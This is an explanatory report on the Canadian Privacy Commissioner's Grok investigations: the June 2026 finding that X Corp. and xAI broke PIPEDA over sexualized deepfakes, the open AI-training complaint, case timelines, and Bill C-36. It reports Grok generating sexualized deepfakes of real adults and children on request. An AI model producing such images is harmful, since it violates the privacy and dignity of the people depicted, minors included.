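The training investigation still appears to be open. No findings, settlement or closure are known as of early December 2026. The last known official mention is in the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's briefing notes of 2 February 2026.

Dufresne spoke to the House of Commons ethics committee that same day. *Statement by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada to the Standing Committee* (Dufresne, 2026) mentions an expanded investigation into X and Grok but describes only the part about deepfakes. He appeared before MPs again on 1 December. *Privacy commissioner offers support for C-34 coexisting with Senate pornography bill* (Collins, 2026) reports that he discussed two legislative efforts to keep minors away from online pornography. It is unclear whether X came up.

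### How an "expansion" became a separate case

On 15 January 2026 the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (OPC) announced that Dufresne was "expanding his current investigation into X Corp." to cover nonconsensual explicit images that people were making with Grok. He also opened a related investigation into xAI. The announcement is the last known one to describe the training question. It used the past tense, stating that the initial investigation "sought to assess" X Corp.'s compliance, but the word "current" indicates that the OPC had not finished that investigation.

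The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada published a report in June that covered only deepfakes, although this announcement had suggested a single investigation of X Corp. and one report on both subjects. In the June report, the Office traced the case to two complaints that Dufresne initiated on 15 January, one against each company, and did not mention Brian Masse's complaint about training.

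"Expansion" therefore seems to describe the OPC's growing interest in X rather than the legal form of the case. Resolving the deepfake complaints would not resolve Masse's, and Dufresne could take the deepfake case to the Federal Court without Masse's consent because he started it himself.

The June report answers two questions: whether X Corp. and xAI had valid consent to use people's information to generate sexualized deepfakes, and whether a reasonable person would consider it appropriate to use that information for an image service capable of producing them. Both concern the images Grok generates for users, not the data xAI trained it on. Even if xAI had trained Grok only on lawfully obtained data, a user could still have given it a stranger's photograph to alter.

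The OPC also narrowed the deepfake case. In January it planned to look at deepfakes "including explicit content", but by June it had limited the case to sexualized deepfakes because of their particular risks.

### The deepfake findings

Grok began generating images in August 2024. By spring 2025, people could ask the @Grok account to create or edit pictures in public threads on X. On 23–24 December 2025, xAI introduced an "Edit Image" button that worked on pictures across the platform, including other users'. Within days, people were using Grok to make sexualized images of real adults and children. The companies told the OPC they became aware of this on 28 December.

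The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok generated about 3 million sexualized deepfakes worldwide between 29 December and 8 January, including more than 23,000 images of children. The OPC cited this estimate but took no position on the exact number. X Corp. told the OPC that, as of 6 March 2026, it had removed 126 posts after reports from users in Canada. This count is a poor measure of how many images Grok made because it excludes images that users in Canada did not report and images that were never posted on X. xAI said it had no reliable way to produce a similar count for the separate Grok app and website.

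On 11 June 2026, the OPC found that both companies had broken PIPEDA in two ways. First, they had no valid consent. The OPC treated a fake image of a real person as that person's personal information. It held that the companies needed express consent because sexualized images are sensitive, can cause serious harm, and are not what people expect when they post a holiday photo. Neither company had a process for getting consent from the people depicted.

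X Corp. and xAI replied that this was not their job, because "users bear primary responsibility for the content that they generate". In their view, the person who typed the request was the one using the information, and was doing so for personal or artistic purposes. The OPC disagreed because the companies had developed the tool, hosted it and offered it as part of a business, and their privacy policies covered collecting what users submitted. Samra, a lawyer at Gowling WLG, took the finding as a warning that AI developers may be accountable for foreseeable misuse of their products.

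This defence would be even weaker in the training case, because users choose which images to request but don't choose to train Grok on other people's posts. X Corp. could at most argue that users are responsible for what they write about others, but that would not justify passing those posts to xAI.

The second violation concerned the appropriate purposes test. The OPC accepted that both companies had a legitimate interest in offering an image generator, but not one that could make sexualized images of people without their consent. It found that the companies could have built in strong safeguards before launch, at a comparable cost, and still offered users an image tool.

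The OPC acknowledged that verifying the consent of everyone in a picture might be impractical on a service like X, but held that this did not reduce the companies' obligations, particularly since their own choices had created the difficulty. By that reasoning, X Corp. could not reduce its obligations by arguing that it was unable to ask millions of Canadians for consent to training. However, the OPC had been more flexible with OpenAI a month earlier, so it is hard to predict which approach it would take with X.

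### What the companies had assessed in advance

X Corp. and xAI had both carried out privacy impact assessments, in which a company identifies the risks of a product and how to reduce them. The OPC found serious gaps in both.

X Corp. had assessed Aurora, the image model that xAI introduced in December 2024. xAI replaced Aurora with a more capable model, Grok Imagine, in July 2025, but X Corp. did not update its assessment until March 2026, more than two months after the deepfakes spread. In the update, it claimed that the incident showed how well its response procedures worked. The OPC pointed out that the companies had taken more than ten days to introduce technical restrictions.

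xAI had assessed Grok in general but not the @Grok account, which it considered just another way to reach existing features. The OPC objected that @Grok posts its images in public threads by default, whereas images made elsewhere in Grok stay private unless the user shares them. Most of the reported problems involved @Grok. xAI's assessment had also considered the risk that people would use Grok for sexual exploitation or blackmail, but had not anticipated that large numbers of users would do so. It rated the periodic generation of sexualized deepfakes as a "low" risk.

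X Corp. told the OPC in March that its measures had cut "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half. It did not give the original total, so the OPC could not tell how many images Grok was still producing.

These gaps give the OPC a good reason to ask X Corp. and xAI for any assessment of the risks of training, and to check whether the companies wrote it before or after they began using Canadians' posts. The gaps do not show that the companies neglected to assess those risks.

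### One refusal and several promises

The OPC's most drastic recommendation was that the companies immediately suspend Grok Imagine on all their products until they could show that their safeguards were sufficient. The companies refused, saying a suspension was unwarranted because they had already strengthened their filters, restricted image generation for people who don't pay, and started looking for violations proactively.

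They agreed to the other recommendations:

- within three months of receiving the report, to update the OPC on xAI's plans for clearer warnings to users and better reporting and risk assessment
- within six months, to put in place a formal process for anticipating privacy problems with image tools and other new products, and to document that they regularly check for sexualized deepfakes
- every year, to provide an independent audit of the safeguards in all versions of Grok, until the problem is fully resolved

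They also promised quarterly reports, with statistics on whether their safeguards were working. In the OPC's view, they had so far described those safeguards but not proved that they worked, so it found the complaints well-founded but not resolved. None of the commitments requires xAI to change what it trains Grok on.

If the companies received the report on the day the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (OPC) published it, the three-month deadline fell on 11 September 2026 and the six-month deadline falls on 11 December. No published update is known as of early December. The companies may still have met the first deadline, because they committed to reporting to the OPC, not to the public. The OPC said in its news release on the findings, *Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigation into the Grok chatbot and sexualized deepfakes* (2026), that it would monitor their progress, but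 it set no date for a public follow-up.

### How long the three AI cases have taken

| Investigation | Opened | Findings | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes made with Grok | January 2026 | 11 June 2026 | Just under 5 months |
| OpenAI's development of ChatGPT | May 2023 | 6 May 2026 | About 3 years |
| X's use of data for AI training | February 2025 | None known | Over 21 months so far |

The OPC hurried the deepfake case, calling the images a "pressing matter" and issuing a single report on both companies to save time. It relied on the companies' written statements and on public sources, including journalists' and researchers' counts of the images. Outsiders cannot examine xAI's training data the way they counted the images, so the deepfake case is a poor guide to how long the training case should take.

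The OpenAI case is closer in subject, but it involved four regulators working under different laws. If the X training case took as long as the OpenAI case, findings would arrive in early 2028.

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (OPC) is not known to have explained why the training case has taken this long, but its workload has grown. According to its annual report, it received 3,044 PIPEDA complaints in the year to 31 March 2026, more than double the previous year's total. It accepted 920 of them, compared with 446 the year before. Initial processing of new complaints took an average of 66 days, against a standard of 28, and the OPC attributed the delay to the volume of complaints.

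That backlog cannot have delayed Masse's complaint at the start, because the OPC accepted it in February 2025, before the year in question began. The extra work may have taken investigators away from the case later, but there is no public evidence that it did.

The training case is clearly slower than most. The OPC closed 672 PIPEDA investigations during the year, after an average of seven months. Investigations still open on 31 March 2026 were two months old on average, while the X case was 13 months old. The two-month average is low partly because the OPC had received so many new complaints, and many of the closed cases were presumably much simpler.

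### The argument over enforcement powers

Dufresne used the deepfake findings to call for a stronger law. In *Statement by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada on investigation into Grok chatbot* (2026), he asked for the power to issue binding orders and impose fines. He also wanted companies to be legally required to build privacy into their products from the start and assess the privacy impact of high-risk activities. Without financial penalties or orders, he said, companies had "a lack of incentive" to respect privacy, according to Narcity's *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law*.

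Dufresne had made a similar case to the ethics committee in February. Michael Barrett, a Conservative MP, asked him whether he lacked the tools to protect Canadians, especially children, from what was happening on X. In the transcript published by openparliament.ca, Dufresne replied that order-making powers should be "a top priority for Parliament", but that he would keep using the tools he had, including joint work with foreign regulators that can issue orders.

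The deepfake case partly supports the Commissioner's argument. He obtained promises of audits, quarterly reports and better risk assessment. But the companies rejected the one recommendation that would have taken the image generator offline, and he could not order them to comply.

The Commissioner's remaining option is the Federal Court, which is slow. On 27 February 2025, the day it announced the X investigation, the OPC asked the court to order Aylo, the company behind Pornhub, to obtain meaningful consent from everyone who appears in intimate content on its sites. Aylo filed its evidence that September, and the OPC reported no hearing in its annual report the following June. The Facebook dispute, still before the Supreme Court, began with findings the OPC published in 2019.

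### A privacy bill that would replace the regulator

Evan Solomon, the minister responsible for AI, responded to the deepfake findings by saying that every company operating in Canada must respect Canadian law. On 15 June 2026, four days after the findings, he introduced Bill C-36, which would replace PIPEDA's privacy rules with a new Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act. The law firm Blakes noted in *Third Time's the Charm* that this is the government's third major attempt at such a reform in six years, after bills in 2020 and 2022.

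The bill contains the kind of penalties Dufresne had asked for. According to the law firm Gowling WLG, a company could face a penalty of up to $10 million or 3% of its gross global revenue, whichever is greater. For certain offences, the maximum would rise to the greater of $25 million or 5%.

However, Dufresne would not impose them. Gowling WLG's *Bill C-36 timeline of developments* (2026) describes a new Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission of Canada. On its campaign page *Fix Bill C-36*, the digital rights group OpenMedia welcomes the bill's stronger consent and deletion rights but objects to taking private-sector enforcement away from the Privacy Commissioner. Cabinet would appoint the new commission, and OpenMedia says the commission would report to Solomon, whose job includes attracting foreign AI investors.

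Global News' *How the federal government's proposed digital regulator would work* reported that experts were divided over putting online safety and privacy under one regulator. Combining them makes some sense for a case like the deepfakes, which raised both issues. OpenMedia's objection is more persuasive for a case like X's training data, where the regulator has to decide whether a large foreign AI company may use Canadians' information. The proposed regulator would answer to a minister who wants such companies to invest, while the OPC reports to Parliament.

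Bill C-36 does not appear to have become law. The official record of the bill, *An Act to enact the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act* (Parliament of Canada, 2026), showed no second-reading debate as of late July. On 19 September, Rijo (2026) reported in *Canada's Bill C-36 sets $10 million privacy fines as Parliament returns* that the bill's fate would depend on the autumn session, and no later vote is known.

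Even if Parliament passes the bill soon, it may not take effect until about 2030, according to Parliament Audit's *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History* (2026), an article on an independent civic website. On that schedule, Dufresne would almost certainly decide the X training case under PIPEDA. It is unclear whether he or the new commission would finish the case if it were still open when the new law took effect.
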